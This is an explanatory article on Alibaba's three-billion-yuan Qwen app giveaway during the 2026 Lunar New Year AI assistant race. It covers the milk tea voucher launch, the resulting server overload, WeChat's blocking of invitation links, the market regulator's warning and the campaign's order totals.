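# Alibaba's three-billion-yuan Qwen app campaign in the 2026 Lunar New Year AI race

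## The Qwen app and the 2026 holiday giveaways

The Qwen app is the consumer AI assistant of Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns the shopping site Taobao. On 6 February 2026, ten days before Lunar New Year's Eve, Alibaba began giving away food, drink and travel vouchers through the app, from an announced pool of 3 billion yuan (about 431 million US dollars). Three rivals ran holiday giveaways for their own assistants: Baidu for Ernie Assistant, Tencent for Yuanbao, and ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, for Doubao. Alibaba had announced three times as much as Tencent and six times as much as Baidu, and its vouchers produced about 200 million orders. But Doubao, already the most used AI assistant in China, by every count had more daily users than the Qwen app at the holiday's peak.

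The app's Chinese name is Qianwen (千问). It runs on Alibaba's Qwen family of language models, which had earned the company a reputation abroad before the app had many users in China.

### From Tongyi to Qwen

Alibaba's earlier assistant, Tongyi, had far fewer monthly users than Doubao. Analysts thought Alibaba had a respected model but lacked a "super entry point", an app that consumers open first and use to reach everything else, according to Chen and Zhang's *Alibaba Turns Qwen From Chatbot to AI Task Performer Across Its Ecosystem* (Yicai, 2026). In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Preps Big Revamp of Flagship AI App to Rival ChatGPT* (2025) cited people familiar with the company's plans, who said it planned to rename the Tongyi apps, make them more like OpenAI's ChatGPT, and add shopping features over the following months. Alibaba hoped to catch up with its rivals and eventually earn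 money from individual users.

Alibaba released the Qwen app as a public beta on 17 November 2025. *Alibaba launches new app to take OpenAI* (Fan, 2025) described it as an upgraded and renamed Tongyi, with web and PC versions released the same day. Within a week people had downloaded the app more than 10 million times, according to Alibaba (2025). It also replaced Quark as Alibaba's main consumer AI product, as KrASIA noted in *Baidu integrates AI into search as rivals pursue superapp ambitions*. In December Alibaba merged two divisions into a business group for Qwen's consumer products, led by vice president Wu Jia.

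### Daily, weekly and monthly users

Companies report an app's use as daily, weekly or monthly active users, which count the different people (or devices) that open it at least once in that period. Someone who opens the app every morning and someone who opens it only once that month each add one to the monthly figure.

If ten people open an app every day of a 30-day month and 90 others open it on one day each, three per day, the app has 13 daily users, 31 weekly users and 100 monthly users. If all 90 instead come on the same day because the app is giving away free drinks, daily users jump to 100 and fall back to ten the next day, while monthly users stay at 100. Retention is the share of new users who still use the app at some later date. If nine of those 90 open it again 30 days after their first visit, 30-day retention is 10 percent.

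Early user counts for the Qwen app differ partly because they don't all cover the same products. AICPB.com, which tracks the popularity of AI products, put the app at 18.34 million monthly users in November, up 149 percent, according to Benzinga's *Alibaba's New AI App Qwen Becomes One Of Fastest-Growing Globally*. That growth rate implies a base of roughly 7.4 million, presumably people who already used Tongyi. Deep News' *Qianwen Surpasses 30 Million MAUs, Launches Four New Features Including AI PPT* (2025) gives a count of more than 30 million 23 days after the launch, which includes the website and PC version as well as the app. Another outside firm, Xsignal, estimated 40 million monthly but only 19 million weekly users within the first 30 days, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba's Qwen app hits 40 million users* (2025). By 15 January 2026, less than two months after the launch, Alibaba (2026)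 was reporting more than 100 million monthly users, with no breakdown by device.

Doubao was well ahead of all of these. The research firm QuestMobile counted 172 million monthly users for it in September 2025, against 145 million for the Chinese start-up DeepSeek's assistant and 32.9 million for Yuanbao. Caixin's *Alibaba Integrates AI Chatbot With Taobao, Alipay* (2026) set those figures beside Alibaba's own 100 million, which makes the race look closer than it was. QuestMobile also counted 155 million weekly users for Doubao in December, more than the Qwen app had in a month. KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead* reports that Doubao passed 100 million daily users, about as many as Alibaba claimed for a month.

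### What the app could buy

Alibaba responded by offering something that Doubao's owner could not easily copy. On 15 January 2026 it connected the Qwen app to five of its own services: Taobao; Taobao Instant Commerce, which delivers meals and drinks quickly; the payment service Alipay; the travel agency Fliggy; and the mapping service Amap. A user could now ask for a coffee, and the app would find one nearby, apply any discount and take payment inside the chat once the user confirmed. At the launch event Wu Jia had the app order 40 cups of bubble tea from a local chain, and they arrived soon afterwards. Chen and Zhang described how Yicai's reporters had to link a Taobao account before the app suggested an Americano from Luckin Coffee, a large Chinese chain.

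The connections were uneven. At first, users could pay inside the chat only for Taobao Instant Commerce orders. For ordinary shopping, the app covered a few product categories, and users finished the purchase on Taobao. Alibaba connected the full Taobao catalogue only in May 2026 (Alibaba, 2026). For passport renewals and social benefits, the app gave guidance and links to official channels. Only invited testers could use a feature that phoned restaurants to make bookings. So in early February, a cup of tea was close to ideal for showing newcomers what the app could do from beginning to end.

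### Red packets

At Lunar New Year older relatives in China give children money in red envelopes, and since 2014 technology companies have used a digital version, the red packet, to win users. Tencent added red packets to its messaging app WeChat that year, and some eight million people exchanged 40 million of them within ten days, according to *China's Web giants do battle over 'hong bao' ahead of New Year* (Girault, 2015). In 2015 Tencent took the idea to the Spring Festival Gala, the New Year's Eve show of the state broadcaster CCTV. Viewers shook their phones 11 billion times for a share of 500 million yuan in money and coupons, according to TechNode's *WeChat Payment clear winner in Tencent Alibaba digital lucky money war* (2015). The gifts served Tencent's purpose because users had to link a bank card to cash out or to receive a larger packet, and could then easily pay through WeChat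 again. Tencent had about 4 percent of China's mobile payments before the first red packets. During 2015 its share rose from 11 to 20 percent while Alipay's fell from 82 to 68 percent. *Gift Contagion in Online Groups* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) attributes this shift to the popularity of red packets. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, called the campaign a "Pearl Harbour-like attack". The number of bank cards it brought in is much less certain. One bank's estimate for 2014 ran from 30 to 100 million new payment users, according to Global Times' *WeChat challenges Alipay*. The 200 million often quoted for 2015 was a rumour when TechNode printed it, although *Games, Memes, and Giveaways*, by the investors Chan and Segal (2020), later gave it as fact.

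### The four campaigns of 2026

The 2026 holiday ran for nine days from 15 February, longer than in most years. Baidu and Tencent both announced their giveaways on 25 January (Caixin, *China’s AI App Developers Lure New Users With Digital Red Envelopes*, 2026), and Baidu's ran until 12 March (Cheng, *Tencent unveils AI-powered social feature amid intense competition*, 2026). Tencent gave users random sums that they could withdraw to their WeChat wallets, and let them share links through which other people could claim cash. It hoped to repeat what WeChat had done in 2015.

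ByteDance had secured its place earlier, through a partnership with CCTV's gala. On 28 December 2025, CCTV's parent company announced that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud computing arm, would be the gala's exclusive AI cloud partner, according to Zhang and Xing's *Volcano Engine Named Exclusive AI Cloud Partner* (2025). Doubao was to supply interactive features for the show. Alibaba had itself paid 41 million US dollars for a gala partnership in 2016, more than five times what Tencent had paid the year before, according to IMD's *The red envelope war*. Caixin's *Alibaba Pledges $432 Million in Lunar New Year AI Subsidy War* (2026) noted that, as of 2 February, ByteDance had not announced a cash giveaway to go with its partnership. The prizes came eight days later, and Caixin's *ByteDance Joins Alibaba, Tencent in Lunar New Year AI Giveaway War* (2026) put their number at more than 100,000.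 The Information, a US technology news outlet, also reported the upper limit on Doubao's cash packets.

| Company and assistant | Announced | Started | Announced sum | Type of reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, Ernie Assistant | 25 January | 26 January | 500 million yuan | Cash red packets, up to 10,000 yuan each |
| Tencent, Yuanbao | 25 January | 1 February | 1 billion yuan | Cash red packets of random size |
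| Alibaba, Qwen app | 2 February | 6 February | 3 billion yuan | Free-order vouchers for use on Alibaba's services, and cash red packets |
| ByteDance, Doubao | 28 December (gala partnership); 10 February (giveaway) | 16 February, during the gala | More than 100,000 prizes, plus cash | Robots, cars and other goods; cash red packets of up to 8,888 yuan |

The sums in the table are not directly comparable. A company that gives away cash spends the money as soon as the user collects it, and the user can spend it anywhere. A voucher costs the company nothing until someone redeems it, and Alibaba's vouchers, worth up to 25 yuan off an order, directed spending to merchants on its own platforms. The table gives no total for ByteDance.

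### Why Alibaba acted when it did

Alibaba's Wu Jia said the campaign was meant above all to give people an excellent experience of the app and encourage them to adopt it, according to Yicai's *Jack Ma Visits Qwen Team*. Caixin wrote that the company's commercial aim was to gain new users and make shopping through an AI assistant a habit.

Alibaba's larger goal was to own the assistant people open first for everyday needs, a position analysts had said it lacked. The Asia Society, a US research and cultural organisation, called this the "default AI entrance" and argued that the Chinese companies were racing to own it. The owner can direct purchases to its own services and collect records of user behaviour that help improve later models. If people began to ask Doubao what to buy, Taobao would depend on a competitor for its customers. The Asia Society also argued that the campaigns would amount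 to expensive traffic-buying if most users left once the subsidies stopped.

Three billion yuan was a modest sum relative to those stakes. It was Alibaba's largest Spring Festival campaign ever, TechNode reported, but it was less than 1 percent of the at least 380 billion yuan the company had already committed over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, models and applications.

The Qwen app's links to Taobao Instant Commerce and Alipay had gone live only on 15 January, so an earlier campaign would have had little to show. Ten days later Baidu and Tencent announced their cash giveaways, and ByteDance already had the gala. Red packets work quickly, and Spring Festival is the strongest moment of the Chinese year for online traffic, as Dao Insights observed in *Big tech, Red packets and the race for AI user loyalty*. A company that sat out the holiday would have left its rivals to compete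 for hundreds of millions of people at home with their phones, and the next comparable chance was a year away.

Alibaba announced the campaign late on 2 February, four days before the first vouchers, with a slogan and few details, according to Chen in *Alibaba to Spend USD420 Million Over Chinese New Year*. Reuters noted in *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026) that the company did not specify whether people would receive cash or coupons. Alibaba may not have settled the details, or it may have been keeping a surprise for launch day. By then the ordering software had been in public testing for about three weeks.

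## The milk tea launch of 6 February

On Friday 6 February Alibaba opened its "Chinese New Year Treat Plan", and the first reward was milk tea. Anyone who updated the Qwen app got a 25-yuan voucher (about 3.60 US dollars), and anyone who brought in a new user got another. More than 300,000 drinks shops accepted the vouchers, including outlets of Heytea, Nayuki's Tea and Luckin, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba AI App Crashes After 3 Billion Yuan Giveaway Sparks Frenzy* (2026). The app reached the top of the free chart in Apple's Chinese App Store and broke down the same day.

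### The voucher rules

Each user could collect up to 21 vouchers worth 525 yuan in all, one for logging in and 20 for successful invitations. 勃潺 (2026) reported these limits and the original expiry date, 23 February, in *千问呼吁:先集满21张免单卡 再慢慢错峰下单*. Chen (2026) reported in *Alibaba Rushes to Bolster AI App After Outages* that the inviter and the new user each received a reward. One new user could therefore cost Alibaba 50 yuan if both people spent their vouchers. Anyone who recruited three friends in one day also entered a draw for prizes worth up to 10,000 yuan. Alibaba's event page listed 12 February as the end of this first wave.

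Besides tea, people could spend the vouchers on New Year goods through Taobao Instant Commerce and on groceries from Hema, Alibaba's supermarket chain. But Alibaba advertised the tea, and most early reports described people ordering it.

These rules gave people strong reasons to act at once, even though the vouchers themselves were good for more than two weeks. A person can be a new user only once. Everyone in a family or an office was therefore competing to invite the same shrinking group of people who didn't yet have the app. Users quoted by 勃潺 understood this well. One wrote that it was all about speed, since friends were still fairly easy to invite, and another wanted to be the first in the family chat group to make a move. By the next day many people were posting screenshots of complete sets of 21. The prize draw pushed in the same direction, because three invitations counted only if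 they all succeeded on one day. (WeChat's decision to block the campaign's links made inviting harder, though evidently not hard enough to prevent the rush.)

So Alibaba caused some of the crowding that followed. Giving each user a fixed number of vouchers, released over several days, would have spread out the same demand, but it would also have produced less excitement and probably fewer new users.

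### How an order worked

The vouchers worked only on orders placed through the assistant. A typical order went like this:

1. The user typed or said something like "I want to order a milk tea".
2. The language model behind the app interpreted the request and looked for suitable drinks on Taobao Instant Commerce.
3. The app showed a few suggestions from shops nearby. The user picked one and described how they liked it.
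4. The app filled in the delivery address and applied the voucher, along with any other discount.
5. The user confirmed the order and paid whatever remained through Alipay, without leaving the chat.
6. Taobao Instant Commerce passed the order to the shop, and a courier collected the drink and delivered it.

This sequence combines Alibaba's description from January with Michigan Public's *China's AI chatbots are advanced and versatile — and begging for more users* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR. For people who already used Alipay, the app had their location and could take payment with one tap. Others had to do some setup first, as Chen and Zhang found.

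The model handles the second, third and fourth steps. Payment and delivery then run much as they would for an order placed in Taobao itself. These two parts need very different systems, which matters for understanding the breakdown.

In an ordinary delivery app, the customer chooses by tapping, and each tap fetches something a server has already stored, such as a list of shops, a menu or a price. Each request takes very little computing, and the company can keep ready-made copies of the most popular pages. A language model has to process the customer's sentence together with the conversation so far, select a service to call, process the result and write a reply. It generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token requires a large calculation on specialised chips. If the customer then asks for less sugar or a different shop, much of this happens again. Discussing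 the launch on 15 February, Wu Jia said that requests to an assistant are more varied and personal than those to a traditional service and need substantially more computing.

It is hard to say how much more for the Qwen app, but a later test gives some idea of what ordering by AI can involve. In June 2026 Luckin released tools that let outside AI agents order its coffee. 懒人, in *我花7万token点了杯咖啡*, connected one of them to a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and bought an orange-flavoured Americano for 13.9 yuan. Setup and ordering took 20 calls to the model and 74,000 tokens. The first attempt failed because the shop's name lacked one word. A search for nearby shops then listed one as 0.29 kilometres away when it was about 10 kilometres away. The computing cost less than 1 yuan on the cheap model that 懒人 had chosen, but would have cost nearly 6 yuan on a leading American one.

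The Qwen app presumably needed far fewer tokens than this, because Alibaba had built its connection to the shops itself and customers didn't have to install anything from a command line. In a second test, more relevant to 6 February, 懒人 ordered through a different agent, WorkBuddy. The first order used 44.87 of the service's credits. The second used only 0.73, about one-sixtieth as much, because the agent already knew the address and the customer's preferences. On the Qwen app's first day of free tea, a large share of customers must have been ordering this way for the first time. If first orders also needed more computing there, Alibaba had to handle a large number of its most demanding orders at once.

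Orders were also only part of the model's workload. During the first six days, people made 4.1 billion requests beginning "Qwen, help me", according to 崔 (2026), in *AI购物时代开启!千问6天AI订单量破1.2亿单*. That's about 34 for every completed order. Many had nothing to do with shopping, since newcomers who had come for tea also asked for New Year greetings, slides, translations and homework help. A forecast based only on expected drink orders would have missed most of this traffic.

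### Fifteen times the forecast

Alibaba began a limited trial at midnight with 50,000 vouchers, which it expected to last until 6 a.m. They were gone in eight minutes. Wu Jia recalled in Deep News' *Qianwen President Wu Jia* that orders kept coming after 2 a.m. and the staff worked through the night.

Once the main giveaway started, Alibaba reported its progress almost hour by hour. It told Chen that it had given out more than a million milk tea vouchers in under three hours. Orders reached five million within five hours and ten million within nine, according to Caixin Global. These hours probably run from the main launch in the morning rather than midnight, because tea shops could hardly have filled five million orders before dawn. The total was 15 million by the end of the day, compared with what Wu Jia said was a forecast of one million.

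Between the fifth and the ninth hour, Alibaba took almost 350 orders a second on average, and peak demand must have been higher. By comparison, a million orders spread evenly over 24 hours would be about 12 a second.

That forecast is a little hard to reconcile with the budget. The full 3 billion yuan would pay for 120 million vouchers of 25 yuan each. At a million orders a day, Alibaba would have spent no more than 450 million yuan, or 15 percent of the pool, by the original expiry date. There are innocent explanations, since the pool also had to cover cash and later rewards, and the planners may have expected a slow start while invitations spread. But Wu Jia was speaking nine days after an embarrassing failure, when it suited the company to present the demand as unforeseeable. The forecast is therefore weaker evidence of how carefully Alibaba had prepared than the 15 million orders are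 of the offer's popularity.

### The breakdown

As soon as the main giveaway began, users in several parts of China temporarily couldn't open the event page, Chen reported. An Alibaba official said the company was "urgently adding resources".

The way an order works suggests that the servers running the model were one weak point. Taobao Instant Commerce is a delivery business built to handle large numbers of orders, whereas the Qwen app had been taking orders for only three weeks, and never during a giveaway of this size. Adding capacity is also harder for a language model than for a website, because the company needs suitable chips that are free and has to load the model onto them before they can handle requests.

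If people couldn't open the event page, some of Alibaba's ordinary web systems were probably having trouble too, because the page can load without a language model.

The forecast of a million orders also does not show how much computing capacity Alibaba had prepared. Wu Jia was forecasting orders for a whole day, but servers need enough capacity for the busiest minute and for every conversation, including those that never lead to an order. Alibaba may have prepared for many more orders than it forecast and still run short.

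Ordering doesn't seem to have slowed for long. Orders averaged a million an hour over the first five hours, which included the outages at the launch, and 1.25 million an hour over the next four. The increase likely came both from Alibaba's extra resources and from people trying again after failing earlier.

The overload continued into Saturday. That morning Alibaba extended the vouchers' expiry date from 23 to 28 February. It said through the Qwen app's account on Weibo, a Chinese social network, that these were the peak days for milk tea, and suggested that people collect all 21 vouchers first and order later, at quieter times. It promised that everyone would be able to use the vouchers they had collected. It added that the vouchers could also buy fish, vegetables, eggs and cakes at Hema, which had relatively ample delivery capacity. So Alibaba was trying to move orders to other days and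 other shops while still encouraging the invitations that brought in more people.

This was not enough, and on Sunday the company announced on Weibo that the app was overloaded and asked users to give it a break. By Monday it had temporarily stopped issuing vouchers. Reuters reporters who asked the assistant to buy things that day got repeated refusals, according to Malay Mail's *Qwen hits capacity* (2026). In one reply, the assistant attributed the problem to too much enthusiasm for AI shopping. The wording of the refusals varied, which suggests that the model was composing each one. If so, Alibaba was using some of its scarce computing capacity to turn customers away. The company declined to comment further on the technical difficulties.

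The failure was awkward for Alibaba because the campaign was meant to show people that they could leave a small errand to the app, and many found that they couldn't. Oman Observer's *China's AI freebies are a show of fear and greed*, a commentary from the following week, called it an "embarrassing, if temporary, glitch" for Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who wanted to show off what the assistant could do. Wu Jia called the campaign a large-scale "AI stress test" for society.

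Alibaba's Hong Kong shares closed 2.88 percent lower on Friday, 6 February, at HK$155. For a company worth about 390 billion US dollars, that is a loss of more than 11 billion, or roughly 25 times the announced cost of the whole giveaway. The fall can't be confidently attributed to the campaign. Drops of that size are not unusual for a large technology stock, and one day's closing price can't separate the effect of the outage from other influences on investors. If investors did react to the campaign, they may have been more worried about another subsidy war than about the outage.

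### Tea shops and couriers

Shops had little warning of the orders that did go through. Some ran out of cups, ingredients or packaging, and many stopped taking orders, according to GDN Online, the website of a newspaper in Bahrain. Videos on Chinese social media and a press photograph from Zhengzhou, a city in central China, showed long queues of couriers outside shops. Elsewhere, dozens of finished drinks sat on counters waiting for couriers.

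Fifteen million orders across 300,000 shops is an average of 50 each, which most tea shops could manage over a full day. But the orders bunched together in a few hours, and a free drink gives people every reason to choose a well-known chain or something more expensive than usual. A popular branch in a busy district might have received several hundred orders on top of its normal trade, while thousands of small shops received hardly any.

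There were probably too few couriers for the tea orders as well, since Alibaba advised customers on Saturday to try Hema because delivery there was less stretched. More computing power would have let more orders through on Friday, but it would also have overwhelmed some shops sooner.

The number of shops that closed or suspended orders is unknown. GDN Online wrote of closures across China, while Michigan Public described chaos at "some takeout shops" and attributed this to videos and reports online. Michigan Public's narrower claim is safer, since people are more likely to post videos of crowded shops than of quiet ones.

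### Did the overload cost Alibaba users?

The dates don't strongly support blaming the breakdown for the campaign's failure to overtake Doubao. QuestMobile counted 73.5 million people using the Qwen app on Saturday 7 February, the day after the breakdown, which was the app's peak by its count. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen App’s CNY Campaign Attracts Over 120 Million Orders* reports that the app also stayed at the top of Apple's free chart for six consecutive days. If 15 million of those 120 million orders came on the first day, the next five days averaged 21 million each, even with the refusals and the pause in vouchers, so people who couldn't get a drink on Friday evidently came back.

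A high daily user count shows that the offer was still attracting people, but not that the app was working for them. Someone who failed to order on Friday and tried again on Saturday was an active user on both days, so the breakdown may even have added to Saturday's number.

The overload could still have done harm. Alibaba stopped issuing vouchers just after the peak, when the campaign had the most attention, so some people who would have joined on Sunday or Monday may never have done so. The overload also gave many newcomers a poor first experience of the assistant, which could have made them less likely to use it once the tea was no longer free. Both effects are hard to measure because there was no comparable group for whom the app worked properly all weekend.

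Still, the first of these would have to be very large to explain the gap with Doubao, which peaked at more than 144 million daily users around the gala on 16 February, about 70 million more than the Qwen app had on its best day. By the gala, Alibaba had been handing out a second wave of vouchers for two days.

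## WeChat's link block and the regulator's warning

On the Friday that the Qwen app ran short of capacity, users also found they couldn't send its invitations through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. A week later, China's market regulator called in Alibaba and other large platforms and told them to rein in their promotions. WeChat's block hindered the campaign's main way of recruiting users, but the regulator's warning had no visible effect on the campaign.

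### Why the invitations needed WeChat

Almost all the vouchers a user could collect were rewards for invitations, so Alibaba was counting on its users to do much of the recruiting. For most people in China, the obvious way to reach someone who didn't have the app is WeChat, which has over a billion monthly users, according to Deep News' *Tencent Wrongly Accused! Users Mistake Yuanbao for Insurance Platform, Demand Refunds*. Alibaba had no messaging app with that reach. Its main rivals were better placed. People can message Doubao inside Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, much as they would a friend, and Tencent has built Yuanbao into WeChat, as Michigan Public described.

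Invitations spread in a chain. A user posts a link or QR code in a family chat group, a cousin opens it and installs the app, and both get a voucher. The cousin now has the same reason to invite people and posts the offer in a group of colleagues.

WeChat can break a chain of invitations when someone taps a link. Huang (2026) reported in *Sticking to the principle of "not disturbing users"* that when WeChat blocked Yuanbao's links, people who tapped one saw a notice that the page contained content inducing them to share or follow. They could still reach the page by copying the address into a separate browser, but some people will always give up at that point. The campaign then loses them and everyone they would have invited.

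A made-up example shows how quickly these losses add up. Suppose 1,000 people start sending invitations, and each new user brings in 0.8 further users on average. The first thousand recruit 800 people, who recruit 640, and so on until the chain has added 4,000. If a block halves the average to 0.4, the chain adds only about 670. Halving the success of each invitation has removed five-sixths of the recruits. (The real averages for the Qwen app aren't public.)

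### The blocks on Yuanbao, Baidu and Qwen

WeChat restricted Yuanbao's links on 4 February, the first day people could withdraw their winnings from Tencent's giveaway. It announced the restriction at 10:26 a.m., citing complaints that the campaign was pushing people to post links repeatedly in group chats. Yuanbao's team replied within about 15 minutes that it was urgently changing how sharing worked, according to 刺猬公社's *微信封禁自家“兄弟”红包，打的什么牌？* (2026).

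The rule, part of WeChat's standards for external links, prohibits "induced sharing", which means offering people a benefit for passing a link on. Yuanbao gave users one extra lottery draw each time someone claimed a red packet through their link, up to 30 extra draws. Huang described the links spreading from family chats to homeowners' groups, and members leaving in annoyance.

Two days later, WeChat blocked the Qwen app's campaign too. Chen reported on 6 February that users couldn't share the campaign's QR-code link on WeChat, and that WeChat had also blocked links to Baidu's giveaway. WeChat said it restricts links to cash red packets because such promotions encourage constant sharing, which disrupts the platform and can amount to harassment. The Qwen app was mostly giving away tea that day, not cash. But its invitation scheme matched the definition of induced sharing at least as well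 as Yuanbao's did, because Alibaba guaranteed a voucher for a successful share, while Yuanbao offered a chance to win something.

### Coded messages

Yuanbao returned to WeChat with "password red packets", Wallstreetcn's *The first AI Spring Festival battle, who won?* (2026) reports. Messages of this type usually carry a code in ordinary text, so there is no link for WeChat to block. The recipient copies the text and opens the app, which recognises the code and shows the reward. This lets users share the offer again, but less effectively than with a working link, which can show the offer to someone who has never heard of the app. The recipient must have the app installed to use the code.

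The Qwen app used codes too, and WeChat responded by stopping people from copying them in chats, according to Particle.news' *Qianwen Extends Festival Giveaway to Feb. 28*. This detail is second-hand because Particle.news is a news aggregator.

### Was Tencent protecting Yuanbao?

Tencent had an obvious motive to obstruct Alibaba because it was running a competing giveaway, and it controlled WeChat, the channel both campaigns needed. Tencent said the rule applied to everyone. On the day WeChat blocked links to Tencent's own Yuanbao app, WeChat's public relations director, Zhou Yi, posted that "we treat everyone equally", with a meme about hitting oneself when one goes crazy.

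The order of events supports Tencent here. WeChat acted against Tencent's own app, Yuanbao, before it acted against Alibaba's. Yuanbao was important to Tencent, whose chief executive, Ma Huateng, had personally endorsed its campaign at the company's annual meeting. Huang called the block a heavy blow to the campaign. Yuanbao and WeChat also belong to separate business groups within Tencent, so the people who run WeChat had their own reasons to care about spam in group chats.

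But the timing also favoured Yuanbao. Its links worked for three full days, long enough to help take it to the top of Apple's free chart, while the Qwen app lost its links on the day the giveaway opened. There is also the matter of an internal Tencent letter, which the Chinese news outlet The Paper reported on 2 February. The letter argued that Yuanbao's campaign was fundamentally different from induced sharing, because anyone could claim a basic red packet without completing a task. 刺猬公社 treated the letter as unconfirmed. If it is genuine, the rule left room for judgement, and Tencent was at first inclined to use that room in Yuanbao's favour. The same defence would have covered the Qwen app, which gave everyone a voucher just for updating it. (To be fair to Tencent, the letter did say that its reasoning applied to outside companies as well.)

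WeChat took the stricter view after Alibaba announced its campaign late on 2 February. The dates fit two explanations equally well. Tencent may have given up Yuanbao's links so that it had grounds for blocking a bigger giveaway. The more ordinary explanation is that complaints about Yuanbao built up for three days until WeChat gave in to them, which set a precedent that let it act at once when the Qwen links appeared.

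The codes would be a better test of equal treatment than the links. If WeChat stopped people from copying the Qwen app's codes but not Yuanbao's, it treated the two apps differently. Wallstreetcn reports that Yuanbao returned with codes and mentions no later block on them, which suggests, but is far from proving, that WeChat allowed them. The claim of equal treatment therefore looks mostly right for links and doubtful for codes. Even an equal rule would have hurt Alibaba more, since Tencent could still reach people through the Yuanbao built into WeChat.

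### What the block cost in users

There seems to be no public count of failed invitations, so the evidence is indirect. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of a Morgan Stanley analysis of QuestMobile's holiday data, the Qwen app went from about 17 million daily users before the campaign to 58.5 million on 6 February and a peak of 73.5 million on 7 February. All of this growth happened while people were having trouble sharing the app's links.

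The giveaway drew 14.8 million participants on the Friday and 19.7 million on the Saturday, only about a quarter of the app's users on those days. Even if every participant was new to the app, most of the growth came from people who opened it without taking part. Some of them presumably wanted a voucher but couldn't load the event page. Others may have read about the free tea in the news or heard about it from a friend, and WeChat's block on links would not have stopped them.

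None of this shows how many people would have come without the block, because it began on the campaign's first day and left no earlier period for comparison. Yuanbao's case is slightly more informative because its links worked for a few days before WeChat blocked them. It was still at the top of Apple's free chart on the day of its block, and lost that place on 6 February to the Qwen app, whose links were also blocked. Yuanbao's daily users peaked on 16 February, 12 days after its block. So a campaign could keep growing without working links, at least if it had cash, codes and a place inside WeChat.

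The block may have done Alibaba little harm during the first weekend, because the Qwen app couldn't serve the people who had already arrived and more invitations would mostly have brought more people it couldn't serve. The loss was probably greater in the following week, once Alibaba had added capacity and users had run out of relatives and colleagues to invite in person. WeChat can't stop someone from scanning a QR code on the phone of a person at the same table, but that doesn't work for an old classmate in another city. The number of such people the campaign missed is unknown, but nothing in the figures points to a loss large enough to explain the gap with Doubao.

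### The regulator's meeting

The State Administration for Market Regulation, China's main market regulator, met with the platforms on Friday 13 February and announced the meeting on Saturday the 14th. Some accounts, including a timeline published with Caixin's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026), date the meeting itself to the 14th.

The regulator called in seven companies: Alibaba, ByteDance's Douyin, Baidu, Tencent, the online retailer JD.com, the food-delivery company Meituan, and Taobao Instant Commerce. Taobao Instant Commerce is Alibaba's delivery service and was handling the free tea.

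The notice was only a few sentences long, judging by the translation in Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation interviewed platform companies* (2026). It required the companies to comply strictly with four laws, which cover unfair competition, prices, consumer rights and e-commerce. It also told them to take primary responsibility for their conduct, standardise their promotions further and eliminate "involutionary" competition. *China market regulator asks internet giants to avoid aggressive promotions* (Cheng, 2026) explains that officials use this term for rivalry so fierce that it reduces profits without producing meaningful innovation. The translated text doesn't mention AI, red packets or any particular campaign, and it sets no spending limit, deadline or penalty.

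It is therefore uncertain how far the regulator had the AI giveaways in mind. Food delivery was an older concern. The regulator had summoned JD.com, Meituan and Ele.me, another Alibaba delivery business, in May and July 2025, and in September a spokesperson said it was watching for price distortions caused by excessive subsidies, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). That history explains three of the names on the list, but not Tencent or Baidu, which had no comparable delivery business but were both giving away cash through their AI assistants. The regulator probably meant both sorts of promotion, and the Qwen campaign was an example of each, since Alibaba was paying people to try an AI assistant by subsidising drinks in a market where its delivery service competed with Meituan and JD.com.

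The regulator also released new antitrust guidelines for internet platforms, *互联网平台反垄断合规指引*, that weekend. Caixin dates them to 14 February, and Jiemian News' *Beijing summons major platforms as scrutiny of "involution" intensifies* dates them to the 13th. The guidelines' stated purpose is to help companies avoid breaching the existing Anti-Monopoly Law. They cover eight areas of risk, including predatory pricing, which seems relevant to the free tea. But the Anti-Monopoly Law wasn't among the four laws the regulator cited at the meeting.

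### What followed the meeting

None of the four AI campaigns visibly changed. Alibaba had scheduled its second wave, with cash red packets of up to 2,888 yuan, to start on the day of the meeting, and it went ahead. On 17 February, four days after the meeting, it said it would extend its promotions. It also moved the vouchers' expiry date a second time, from 28 February to 3 March. ByteDance handed out its prizes around the gala as planned. Tencent's campaign did end on 17 February, but Deep News had reported that closing date almost two weeks earlier.

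The companies may have made changes that outsiders couldn't see, such as dropping plans to spend more, but the wording of the notice didn't require them to drop such plans. A company could tidy up the terms of its promotions and tell the regulator it had standardised them, while giving away as much as before.

The regulator returned to subsidies at a press conference on 7 July, where it reviewed its work since January. *市场监管总局“反内卷”半年报* (陈, 2026) reports that this work included repeated meetings with platforms, an investigation of e-commerce subsidies and ten draft rules on subsidies by food-delivery platforms. The regulator also announced that it had fined seven platforms, including Taobao and Taobao Instant Commerce, a total of 3.597 billion yuan. The fines were for letting unlicensed food sellers trade, not for the holiday giveaways.

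The draft rules matter more for a campaign like Alibaba's. If the final version covers vouchers for delivered drinks that an AI assistant gives out, it could restrict a repeat of the milk tea offer. But the regulator had been pressing the delivery companies since May 2025 and might well have written such rules even without the Qwen campaign.

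## Two hundred million orders and their cost

The regulator's meeting on 13 February came between two rounds of Alibaba's vouchers. People could collect the first set until midnight the night before, and the company was still working out what to offer next. By then the Qwen app had taken more than 120 million orders, and by 23 February nearly 200 million. Alibaba spent well over the 3 billion yuan it had announced, though the exact sum is unknown.

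### The second wave

Chen reported on the opening day that the event page advertised a second wave from 13 February, with cash red packets of up to 2,888 yuan. But many users complained that 21 vouchers were not enough, according to Deep News' *Doubao Enters AI Red Packet Competition with Top Prizes Reaching 8888 Yuan*. On the afternoon of the 13th, the Qwen team replied that it was working through the night on a solution, and joked that it needed a rest after a week of handing out vouchers.

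The new vouchers arrived at 3 p.m. the next day, so the second wave began on 14 February, a day later than planned. Deep News gave the same date when it reported remarks Wu Jia made on the 15th. The cash may still have started on the 13th as scheduled, but Deep News' reports from that weekend describe only vouchers.

Each person could collect up to ten "super" vouchers of 25 yuan until Lunar New Year's Day, 17 February, again mostly by inviting new users, according to Deep News' *Qianwen Extends Free Service by Three Days*. Including the first 21 vouchers, one person could collect up to 775 yuan.

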